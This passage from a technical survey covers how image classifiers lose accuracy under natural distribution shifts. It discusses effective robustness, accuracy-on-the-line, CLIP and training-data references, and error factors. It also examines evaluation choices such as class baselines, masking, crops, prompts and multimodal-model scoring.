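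Even the 23.8 points that CLIP lost on generated backgrounds would leave almost half of the drop on ObjectNet unexplained. Other changes can lower accuracy just as much. When Agarwal and colleagues also changed the viewpoint in their edited pictures, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 52.2% to 26.1%. Shrinking the object lowered it to 25.0%.

These effects probably do not simply add together. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the object, the share of the same model's errors that they traced to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. An unusual room may therefore reduce accuracy only a little for a large, upright kettle but much more for a small one on its side. If so, no fixed share of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet can be attributed to the background alone.

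## Comparing hundreds of models across the test sets

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether any method helps on new pictures by more than its effect on ordinary accuracy would explain. They used existing test sets unchanged and collected about a billion predictions, whereas experiments on backgrounds and textures change one property of the pictures and usually test a few dozen networks at most. They divided the models into 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet alone, 86 trained or designed to be more robust, and 30 trained on much more data, though these counts add up to only 194.

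### Effective robustness

Suppose network A scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on a new one, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Ranking the two by their accuracy on the new set would hide this difference. But the size of the loss is not a fair measure either, because it normally varies with a network's original accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what a standard network of the same original accuracy would score on the new set. The difference is its effective robustness:

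ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the original set)

The baseline β comes from a line fitted to the standard networks alone. The fit uses log odds, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), instead of raw percentages:

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

This scale is close to the probit scale, on which the skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues predicts a straight line.

Two of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested are enough to draw a rough baseline for ImageNetV2.

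1. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the original images and 44.0% on the new ones, which are log odds of 0.26 and −0.24. PNASNet scored 82.9% and 72.2%, or 1.58 and 0.95.
2. The line through these two points has w = 0.91 and b = −0.48.
3. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on the original images, or log odds of 2.02. The line predicts 0.91 × 2.02 − 0.48 = 1.36 on the new ones, which is about 79.5%.

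The fit to all the standard networks gives almost the same prediction, 79.7%. EfficientNet-L2 scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. Its accuracy gap was 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

A method can raise effective robustness and be useless if it greatly lowers accuracy on the original test set and lowers accuracy on the new one by slightly less. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a network's accuracy on the new set. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

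### Which methods moved networks off the line

On ImageNetV2, hardly any did. The table shows some of the 204 models.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on four kinds of corruption | 72.7 | 0.1 |
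| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4 | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-B8, AdvProp | 85.4 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million extra images | 79.2 | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million extra images | 88.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×32d), a billion Instagram images | 85.1 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 2.1 |

Differences in effective robustness of less than a point mean little. Several ResNet-50s in the study used no robustness method and differed only in who trained them and how, yet their effective robustness ranged from −0.8 to 0.3. The gains from corruption-based augmentation and adversarial training are about as small as this variation. Some networks trained on more data show larger gains, but they still lose most of the accuracy that a standard network would lose.

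Results on ObjectNet were similar to those on ImageNetV2. Standard networks stayed close to a line (r² = 0.95, compared with 1.00 for ImageNetV2), and the main exceptions among the accurate networks were trained on much more data. DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on either test set. The robustness methods made little difference on ImageNet-A, where the trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy because the images were filtered using that model.

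Some methods helped far more on ImageNet-R. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix gained nothing on ImageNetV2 but had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and it was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without adversarial training. Adversarial training doesn't always raise accuracy, though. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was less accurate on ImageNet-R than an ordinary ResNet-50. The most accurate network without extra data used AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, and scored 57.8%. Results on ImageNet-Sketch followed much the same pattern.

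The largest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, 29.1 points, came from extra training data. But several ResNets trained on 100 million Flickr images or on the full ImageNet collection had zero or negative effective robustness. This may be because some collections contain more renditions than others, but Taori and colleagues could not check.

To test whether the amount of data matters by itself, Taori and colleagues trained some networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and others on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. Accuracy fell on both the original images and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the line. More pictures of the same kind improve accuracy on both sets, but moving a network off the line probably requires pictures that differ from ImageNet's.

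### Robustness to artificial changes

Networks' resistance to corruptions such as noise and blur, or to adversarial perturbations, was at most weakly correlated with their effective robustness on the natural sets. Researchers often test on these changes hoping the results will carry over to real pictures. On ImageNetV2 the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. On ObjectNet the correlations were −0.01 and −0.26, and on ImageNet-A there was no correlation.

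ImageNet-R is again a partial exception. The overall correlations were only 0.35 and 0.30, but among networks with robustness methods other than adversarial training, corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.76. This fits the success of DeepAugment.

Averages over many corruptions could hide one that is a good proxy for natural shifts, so Taori and colleagues checked each separately. They found that robustness to changed brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But training a ResNet-50 on pictures with changed brightness gave it an effective robustness of −0.3, no better than ordinary networks.

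### How far the linear trend extends

In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues looked for the same trend in more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. On ImageNetV2, a line on the probit scale fitted the accuracies of 219 models with an R² of 0.996. For CIFAR-10 and a replication of its test set, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests lay on the same line as neural networks, although they work quite differently. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on fewer images moved it along the line but not away from it.

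The trend also held for satellite photographs from later years, but it failed for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse after the shift.

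Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of when to expect a line. Each picture is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, whose averages are μ and −μ, with random variation of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the class averages a distance c in a random direction Δ. The probability becomes

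Φ((α θ·μ + c θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖))

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. On the probit scale, each classifier's new accuracy is then about α/γ times its old accuracy, so the classifiers fall close to a straight line.

The argument depends on Δ being unrelated to the classifiers. If someone chooses the shift knowing how particular classifiers behave, the linear relationship can fail, much as it does on ImageNet-A. A classifier whose extra training data contain information about the shift can be above the line, like the Instagram networks on ImageNet-R. The model is far simpler than real photographs, but it gives a plausible reason why the two main exceptions involve images chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and unusual training data.

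### When two test sets rank models alike

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet rank standard networks in nearly the same order, but this is weak evidence that they test the same ability. If accuracy on the original ImageNet test explains practically all the variation on one set and 95% on the other, the two sets' scores must have a correlation of about √0.95, or 0.97, even if the sets have nothing else in common.

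General accuracy can also make other measures seem more closely related than they are. An earlier study of video frames found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on videos and accuracy on pictures with altered colours. When Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness instead, the correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.5. They also used more carefully checked videos, which may explain part of the difference.

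Effective robustness is therefore the better basis for comparing test sets. DeepAugment with AugMix gives 10.2 points on ImageNet-R and none on ImageNetV2, so the two sets must measure different properties of a network. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch agree much more closely on this measure, but partly because they share drawings.

### Models that did not train on ImageNet

The baseline assumes that the original test set resembles every network's training pictures, which is not true for CLIP and other models trained on web images. For example, two networks might both score 50% on ImageNetV2. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 63% on the original test set, which puts it on the line of Recht and colleagues. The second was trained on web images and scores 58% on the original test set. That line predicts 44% for the second network on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is 6 points,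 even though it is no more accurate there than the first. The difference in effective robustness comes entirely from the first network's advantage on the kind of pictures it was trained on.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed the problem by changing the reference. It compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when the reference was held-out YFCC images.

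They therefore predict accuracy on the new set from both references at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

Here x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y is its accuracy on held-out images from the other source. The other source has no class labels, so Shi and colleagues matched its captions with ImageNet's class names. They fitted the plane to models they trained on each source alone and on mixtures of the two. The table shows the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION.

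| Test set | ImageNet as the only reference (points) | ImageNet and LAION as references (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears, and the predictions become much more accurate. Across all the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, R² on ImageNet-R rises from 0.22 to 0.98. Larger CLIP models left out of the fit still have an effective robustness of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8, so the plane may not extend perfectly to them.

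Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are not more robust than ordinary classifiers once both references are taken into account. This conclusion is harder to interpret for drawings. LAION contains many renditions, so its held-out images probably do too, and accuracy on them partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Adjusting for this accuracy removes some of the ability that ImageNet-R is supposed to test. The adjustment shows only that CLIP does about as well as expected from its training data.

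The method also requires knowing a model's training data, which rules out models whose data is private, including OpenAI's original CLIP. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because its filter breaks the trend.

### Where newer models closed the gap

Raw scores show how much the choice of training data matters. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) lists the results OpenAI published in 2021 for a large CLIP model. The table compares them with those of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 from the studies in earlier sections, except on ImageNet-Sketch, where the ResNet score comes from the slightly smaller ResNet-101.

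| Test set | Classes | ResNet (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 29 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 41.3 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 27.6 | 60.2 |

CLIP classified the pictures by comparing them with written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. The two models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Their accuracies differ by only 3 points on ImageNetV2, but by 33 to 71 points on the other four sets. ImageNetV2 therefore shows little difference between models beyond what ImageNet already shows.

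These scores are five years old and do not show how current models rank. By 2023, Richards and colleagues had described the usual ImageNet variants as close to saturated, because the best models did about as well on them as on ImageNet itself.

Researchers still use the sets in 2026, often to compare ways of adapting or prompting CLIP. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) tests on the same four sets as Huang and colleagues. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces ImageNetV2 with ObjectNet and tells the model what kind of picture to expect. Its text for ImageNet-Sketch is "This is a sketch of" followed by the class name, but it uses the same wording for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as for ordinary photographs. A hint about the type of picture makes the task slightly easier than if the model weren't told about the change.

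### Which properties go with errors

Average scores do not identify the pictures that cause trouble. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues approached this from inside ImageNet, by using their annotations of sixteen factors to study the errors of 2,200 models. They kept the most important factor for each image, which they chose by comparing the annotator's written explanation with the factors the annotator had ticked. For each factor, they then calculated

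error ratio = error rate on images with that factor / error rate on all images

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy, for example, had error ratios between 2.0 and 2.1 for texture, objects hidden behind others, and subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class). It got roughly a third of these images wrong, compared with 16% overall. It did better than its own average on images that differed mainly in pose, brightness or pattern.

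The other models had much the same strengths and weaknesses, whatever their architecture or training method. Larger training sets improved accuracy across the factors, while robustness methods made no significant difference, as Taori and colleagues had found for whole test sets. In a controlled experiment with ResNet-50, augmentation with random colour changes made the network more robust to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose.

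A factor can have a high error ratio and still account for few errors if it is rare. Texture is the main factor for only 283 of the 50,000 validation images, subcategory for 586 and a blocking object for 80. At twice the average error rate, these 949 images would account for about 300 of the transformer's 8,000 errors, or 4%. Pose and background are the main factors for nearly 30,000 images, which would account for more than half of all errors even if their error rate were a tenth below average.

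The pose results also do not contradict the large drops that Abbas and Deny found when they rotated computer-rendered objects. An ImageNet-X annotator could tick "pose" because a dog faced left or sat in a different part of the picture. Very few ImageNet photographs show a chair on its side, so ImageNet-X gives little information about the poses that ObjectNet requested.

Two features of the annotations make it risky to treat the factors as causes. The "typical" images used for comparison were those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, and later networks recognise 99.4% of them. The factors therefore describe how an image differs from those that networks classify easily. Wrong labels are also more common among images with the factors on which models are least accurate, so some of the apparent errors on unusual textures or breeds may be labelling mistakes.

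### Do gains carry over to photographs from other regions?

Richards and colleagues tested 98 models on two collections of everyday objects from around the world. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs from homes in 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. In both, the people who took the photographs also labelled them. The team fitted lines relating the models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on each of the other sets.

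| Test set | Points gained per point on ImageNet | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Models that do better on ImageNet reliably do better on DollarStreet too, but each point gained on ImageNet brings only about half a point on DollarStreet. Progress on the ImageNet variants was more than twice as fast as on DollarStreet, so a team that judged its models by ObjectNet or ImageNet-R alone would overestimate how much they had improved on DollarStreet's household photographs.

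The accuracy gap between regions also grew. On DollarStreet, the gap between European and African photographs averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. It more than tripled between the weakest and strongest models in the study. Part of this growth is expected, since a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. But accuracy also improved almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones. On GeoDE, higher ImageNet accuracy was not associated with a smaller gap.

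One of the team's own experiments complicates the comparison of rates of progress. They retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training photographs. Accuracy on its test photographs rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The visual features were evidently good enough to recognise most of the objects, so much of the original error came from how the last layer connected those features to class names. Some of that error may come from a poor match between DollarStreet's categories and ImageNet's, which would limit every model's accuracy and make progress look slow.

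The mismatch cannot explain everything, because the retrained model also improved on GeoDE, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the regional gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The model was not trained on any of GeoDE's photographs, and the two collections have different classes.

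## Evaluation choices that change the reported gap

Scoring decisions, such as how to match DollarStreet's categories to ImageNet's, also affect results on the other test sets. Two teams can test the same network on the same pictures and report accuracy gaps that differ by more than 10 points if they use different classes for the baseline, crop the pictures differently or require the model's output in a different form.

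### The baseline for a 200-class test set

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the reported gap depends on whether the comparison uses all the original validation images or only those from the same 200 classes. In results from Hendrycks and colleagues, ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R, 76.1% on the full validation set, and 92.1% on the 200-class subset. Its gap on ImageNet-R is therefore 40.0 percentage points relative to the full set and 56.0 points relative to the subset.

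- With all 1,000 classes as the baseline, the gap is 76.1 − 36.1 = 40.0 points.
- With the same 200 classes as the baseline, the gap is 92.1 − 36.1 = 56.0 points.

Only the second calculation compares two versions of the same task. The error in the first, 16 points here, varies from network to network.

| Network | 1,000 classes (%) | Same 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Gap from 1,000 classes | Gap from 200 classes |
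|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, artwork styles | 74.6 | 91.1 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 53.8 | 74.9 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 82.2 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 6.4 | 20.1 |

Adversarial training seems to shrink ResNet-50's gap by 17.6 points if the wrong baseline is used, but the reduction is 12.5 points with the right one. The adversarially trained network is less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image set in the table.

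To match the classes, the evaluator leaves out the original images of the other 800 classes and also masks those classes, which means the network can't give any of them as an answer. For example, ImageNet has three classes of poodle, but ImageNet-R includes only the toy and the standard poodle. Suppose a network is given a drawing of a toy poodle and assigns a probability of 0.40 to "miniature poodle", 0.35 to "toy poodle" and 0.10 to "standard poodle". Without masking, its answer is "miniature poodle", which is wrong, but masking changes the answer to "toy poodle", which is right.

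Masking either raises accuracy or leaves it unchanged, because a correct class that outscores the 999 others also outscores the 199 that remain. Masking the outputs only on the new test set therefore makes the reported gap too small, and masking them only on the original images makes it too large.

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, scored networks on ImageNet-A with the outputs for the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-A effectively set to zero. This works for probabilities, which are never negative. It can fail for a network's raw scores, because zero is higher than a negative score, so an evaluator using raw scores has to remove those classes instead.

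ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also need separate baselines, because their lists of 200 classes differ. Hendrycks and colleagues left "snow leopard" out of ImageNet-A as too rare, but ImageNet-R includes it. The number of images per class also has a small effect. ImageNet has exactly 50 validation images for each class. ImageNet-A averages 37.5 per class but has 80 of dragonflies, so dragonflies have about twice the weight in the ImageNet-A score that they have in its baseline, unless the evaluator averages per-class accuracies.

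Some papers give no baseline for measuring the gap. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* lists 59.5% for an unadapted vision transformer on ImageNet-R, 75.4% on ImageNetV2 and 44.9% on ImageNet-Sketch, then averages the three. These figures are enough to compare methods of adapting that transformer, which is the paper's aim, but not to calculate the gap on ImageNet-R. The paper also states that ResNet-50s had misclassified every image in ImageNet-R. That describes ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 scores 36% on ImageNet-R, which would hardly be possible if the images had been chosen this way.

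### Matching ObjectNet's classes to ImageNet's

The choice of baseline matters much less for ObjectNet than for ImageNet-R, where using all 1,000 ImageNet classes understates the gap by 16 points. Barbu and colleagues plot each network's ImageNet accuracy on all 1,000 classes and on the classes that overlap with ObjectNet's, and they describe the overlapping classes as only slightly harder than average. Using all 1,000 classes would therefore overstate the ObjectNet gap a little.

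The team probably counted any answer outside the 113 shared classes as an error. If the networks had chosen only among those classes, which are mostly quite different from one another, their accuracy on the original images should have been well above the 1,000-class figure, but it was slightly below.

Masking, which limits a network's predictions to the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, affects how much clutter lowers the score. ObjectNet leaves out objects that are hard to move, but they still appear in the backgrounds of its photos, and ImageNet has classes for several of them, including refrigerators, bathtubs and washbasins. If all 1,000 classes are allowed, a network that predicts "refrigerator" for a kettle standing in front of one is marked wrong. With masking, it cannot make that prediction and may get the kettle right. Masked scores are better for studying how well a network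 recognises the object itself, while unmasked scores are closer to ordinary use, where background objects are not ruled out in advance.

ObjectNet's classes also tend to be broader than ImageNet's. The Hugging Face copy of ObjectNet lists the matching ImageNet classes for each shared class. "Bicycle", for example, would naturally match both "mountain bike" and "bicycle-built-for-two". An evaluator can score a prediction in at least two ways. Suppose a network gives 0.30 to "tricycle", 0.25 to "mountain bike" and 0.20 to "bicycle-built-for-two". If the single highest class has to be on the list, the network is wrong. If the evaluator first adds up the probabilities of all matching classes, "bicycle" gets 0.45 and the network is right.

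Evaluators need to apply the same scoring rule to the ImageNet baseline as to the shifted test set. Suppose a network labels 80% of ImageNet's mountain bikes correctly and calls another 10% tandems. On ObjectNet, both answers would count as a bicycle, so the fair baseline for these images is 90%. Using 80% would understate the gap for this class by 10 percentage points.

### Image size, crops and borders

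Most networks take a square image of fixed size, so the evaluator has to shrink and crop each photograph. A common procedure shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and crops the central 224 by 224 square. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4 to 3, this square covers only 57% of the picture. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) tested its networks on ObjectNet with larger inputs, shrinking the shorter side to 512 pixels and cropping to 480 by 480. This keeps 66% of the same photograph and, more importantly, doubles the resolution. An object a tenth as wide as the photograph is then 68 pixels wide instead of 34.

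Cropping can make a picture easier or harder to classify. It makes a central object larger relative to the frame and removes some of the surrounding clutter, but it may cut off an object near the edge. ObjectNet's objects are mostly centred, so cropping should remove little of them. The same crop would remove more from a test set with more off-centre objects, and part of that test set's accuracy gap would come from the crop.

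Image preparation can differ even within one paper. Kolesnikov and colleagues resized whole ImageNet test images to a fixed size without cropping them, but prepared ObjectNet images differently. Their largest network, trained on about 300 million images, had a top-1 accuracy of 87.5% on ImageNet and 58.7% on ObjectNet. That 28.8-point gap also reflects the differences in image preparation and in the number of classes, which was 1,000 for ImageNet and 113 for ObjectNet. For ObjectNet, they emphasise the top-5 accuracy of 80.0%. The gap in top-5 accuracy is 18.5 points.

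Borji suspected that the published ObjectNet scores relied on averaging predictions over several altered copies of each picture. This is a legitimate way to classify a picture, but the evaluator has to do the same for the baseline.

The red border around ObjectNet pictures is two pixels wide in the original files, according to a note on the Hugging Face copy of Barbu and colleagues' dataset, although the descriptions give one pixel. Code that removes only one pixel leaves a thin red frame around every picture. A central crop like the ones above removes the frame anyway, but a procedure that uses the whole picture keeps it. The frame probably has little effect on accuracy, though none of the original ImageNet pictures have it.

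Removing test images that have near-copies in the training data made little difference to accuracy in one study. Kolesnikov and colleagues found near-copies of 6,470 ImageNet validation images, 13% of the validation set, among their 300 million training images. Accuracy was 87.8% on the full validation set and 87.9% without those images.

### Why the best of many crops is not an accuracy

If the crop matters this much, it is natural to ask how well a network could do with the right crop for each picture. Taesiri and colleagues (2023) studied this question by zooming in on different parts of an image. Behind their test set ImageNet-Hard, with its 324 crops per image, is a generous way of scoring, in which a picture counts as solved if any crop gives the right answer:

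best-of-k score = share of images for which at least one of k crops gives the right class

A score of this kind is useful for finding images that zooming cannot help the model classify correctly, but it is not an accuracy, because the evaluator has to look at the label to know which of the 324 answers to keep. A user without the label would see a list of different answers and not know which to trust.

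Random guessing shows how large the effect can be. If a program ignores the picture and names a random class for each of 324 crops, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.999³²⁴, or about 28%, with 1,000 classes and 1 − 0.995³²⁴, or about 80%, with 200 classes. With one guess per picture, its accuracy would be 0.1% or 0.5%. A real network gains less from repeated tries because crops of one picture resemble each other, so it gives far fewer distinct answers. But the gain is still partly luck, and it is greater on test sets with fewer classes.

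The best-of-k score is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the k crops and reports the network's answer for it. A method that picks the crop without using the label, for example by the network's confidence, will score below this bound, and only its score can be compared with ordinary accuracy. The object boxes that people drew on ObjectNet have a milder version of this problem, because the annotators knew which object was labeled.

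The filter used to build ImageNet-A kept a photograph only if two ResNet-50s misclassified all ten crops of it, so both networks score zero on the set even when one correct crop out of ten counts as a success. Checking only the central crop would have let many more photographs through, and other networks would probably have scored higher on the resulting set.

### The version of ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 consists of three test sets, and "accuracy on ImageNetV2" can refer to any of them. The choice can reverse the sign of the gap, because networks lose accuracy on MatchedFrequency but gain some on TopImages. Recht and colleagues reported that top-5 accuracy rose from 92.9% on the original images to 94.7% on TopImages for ResNet-50, and from 93.2% to 95.2% for ResNet-152. One of the old Fisher vector classifiers did not benefit from the easier pictures, scoring 49.9% on the original images and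 49.8% on TopImages.

The name MatchedFrequency can be misread. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* uses this version but describes the images as matching the class frequencies of the original validation set. The makers matched the selection frequency. All three versions have ten images per class, so class frequencies cannot distinguish them.

### Absolute drops, relative drops and error ratios

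Once the classes and images are chosen, a loss of accuracy can still be reported as an accuracy gap, a relative drop or an error ratio. The relative drop divides the gap by the old accuracy, which gives the share of the network's correct answers that it has lost. The error ratio divides the new error rate by the old one. The table applies all three to the ImageNet-R results of Hendrycks and colleagues, using a baseline with the same 200 classes.

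| Network | Gap (points) | Relative drop (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, artwork styles | 49.6 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 43.5 | 58.1 | 2.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 20.1 | 21.0 | 5.9 |

Adversarial training looks more robust than training with artwork styles when measured by the gap, but less robust when measured by the relative drop. The adversarially trained network looks the most robust of the four by error ratio, ahead of the Instagram network, even though it gets 68.6% of ImageNet-R wrong and the Instagram network gets 24.2% wrong. The adversarially trained network has a low ratio because it already makes so many mistakes on ordinary photographs.

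These measures are all valid, but each favours a different kind of network. The error ratio makes networks that were nearly perfect on the original test set look worse, while the gap makes networks that had little accuracy to lose look better. Effective robustness corrects for a network's starting accuracy, but the result depends on the reference set. If a paper reports accuracy on both test sets, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

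### Class names and prompts for zero-shot classifiers

A zero-shot classifier such as CLIP has no fixed outputs for ImageNet's classes. The evaluator writes a short text for each class, and the model turns the picture into a list of numbers v and each text into a list t of the same length. The model's answer is the class whose text points in the direction closest to the picture's:

similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

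The wording of the texts is therefore part of the classifier. Changing one class name can also change the predictions for pictures of other classes, because the classifier compares each picture with all the texts and picks the best match.

Some ImageNet class names are ambiguous when used as text prompts for a zero-shot classifier. For example, "crane" is the name of both a bird class and a machine class. If the evaluator uses the bare word for both, the prompts are identical and the model cannot tell the classes apart. If the program breaks every tie in favour of the first class, the second scores 0%. This lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 classes, but each class accounts for about 0.5 points in a 200-class test set.

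Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, use class names that some of them had rewritten by hand in earlier work. They still found imperfections in the names but did not measure the effect on accuracy. They also note that learning the best text representation for each class from data raises accuracy, but the classifier is then no longer zero-shot.

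Each of these choices can change the gap as well as the score. Refining the names against ImageNet's validation photographs may improve the baseline more than it improves accuracy on drawings, which widens the gap. A prompt that names the kind of picture, like the one for sketches in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, probably shrinks the gap. Averaging over many phrasings, some of which mention drawings or toys, is a compromise if the evaluator uses the same phrasings for the original images. The number of names matters for the same reason as masking, because matching an ImageNet-R picture to one of 200 names is easier than matching it to one of 1,000.

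### Scoring multimodal language models

Evaluating models that answer questions about images in words requires even more choices. Kisel and colleagues tested five such models on 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes and compared three ways of asking the questions.

With a fixed list, the model receives all 1,000 class names and is asked to choose one. GPT-4o gave an answer that was not on the list for 5.3% of the images, and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. The evaluator can count these answers as errors or use a text model to convert each one to the class name closest in meaning. With free answers, the model gets no list, only a few examples of how specific to be, and the evaluator converts every answer in the same way. With multiple choice, the model sees four class names, one of which is correct.

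The table shows accuracy against the original ImageNet labels for the four models that could take the full list.

| Model | Fixed list, other answers wrong (%) | Fixed list, other answers converted (%) | Free answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision gains 18.6 points when it can answer freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 class names, while GPT-4o loses 4.5. LLaVA-OneVision is more than 20 points behind InternVL3.5 with the strict fixed list, but ahead of it with free answers. Its low score with the list is mostly due to difficulty handling 1,000 names rather than difficulty recognising objects. Earlier studies had generally found free answers less accurate than a fixed list. Kisel and colleagues attribute this to the crude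 way those studies converted answers to classes, which was to look for the exact class name in the model's text.

Models score much higher on multiple choice than when they choose from the full list of classes. On a sample of 625 images, one per class, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, 90.7% when they were classes that a strong ImageNet network tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% with the full list. The images and the model were the same each time, so the format alone changed the score by up to 25 points, about twice the usual drop on ImageNetV2. The published margins of error are at most about 0.2 points, but they cover only repeated runs on the same images. Sampling only 625 images adds an uncertainty of about 3 points either way to the full-list score.

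Random wrong options remove most of what makes the task hard. If the options are "toy poodle", "volcano", "harp" and "bagel", the model does not need to tell dog breeds apart or guess which of several objects the label refers to. An accuracy of 99.6% also leaves almost no room to measure a shift, because two models of very different ability can both score close to 100%.

These experiments used ImageNet's own photographs, so they do not show how much each format would change the gap on the later test sets, but there are reasons to expect some effect. On ImageNet-R, a model that answers freely could describe a folded paper bird as "origami", and the conversion would then have to match a word for the material to the nearest of the 200 class names. A fixed list avoids this. A gap between free answers on ImageNet-R and fixed-list answers on ImageNet would therefore combine the change of medium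 with the change of format.

The choice of labels also affects some models' scores more than others'. When Kisel and colleagues replaced the original labels with their own, which allow several answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6.0 points, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, fell by 0.1. The difference between the two models shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points. A small part of the narrowing comes from how the team scored the 4.3% of images for which they found no valid ImageNet label. They counted every answer on these images as correct. Excluding the images would lower GPT-4o's new score by about 0.8 points and EVA-02's by about 0.4.

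### What a paper should state

For other researchers to compare or reproduce a gap, a paper needs to give at least the following.

- The accuracy on both the original and the new images, and whether it is top-1, top-5 or multi-label accuracy.
- The classes in each score, and whether the model could give answers outside them.
- For ObjectNet, the table that matches its classes to ImageNet's, and the rule for classes with several matches.
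- For ImageNetV2, the version.
- The input size, the crop, the treatment of ObjectNet's border, and the number of crops or copies behind each prediction.
- For models that use text, the exact class names and prompts, the answer format, and what happens to answers that are not on the list.
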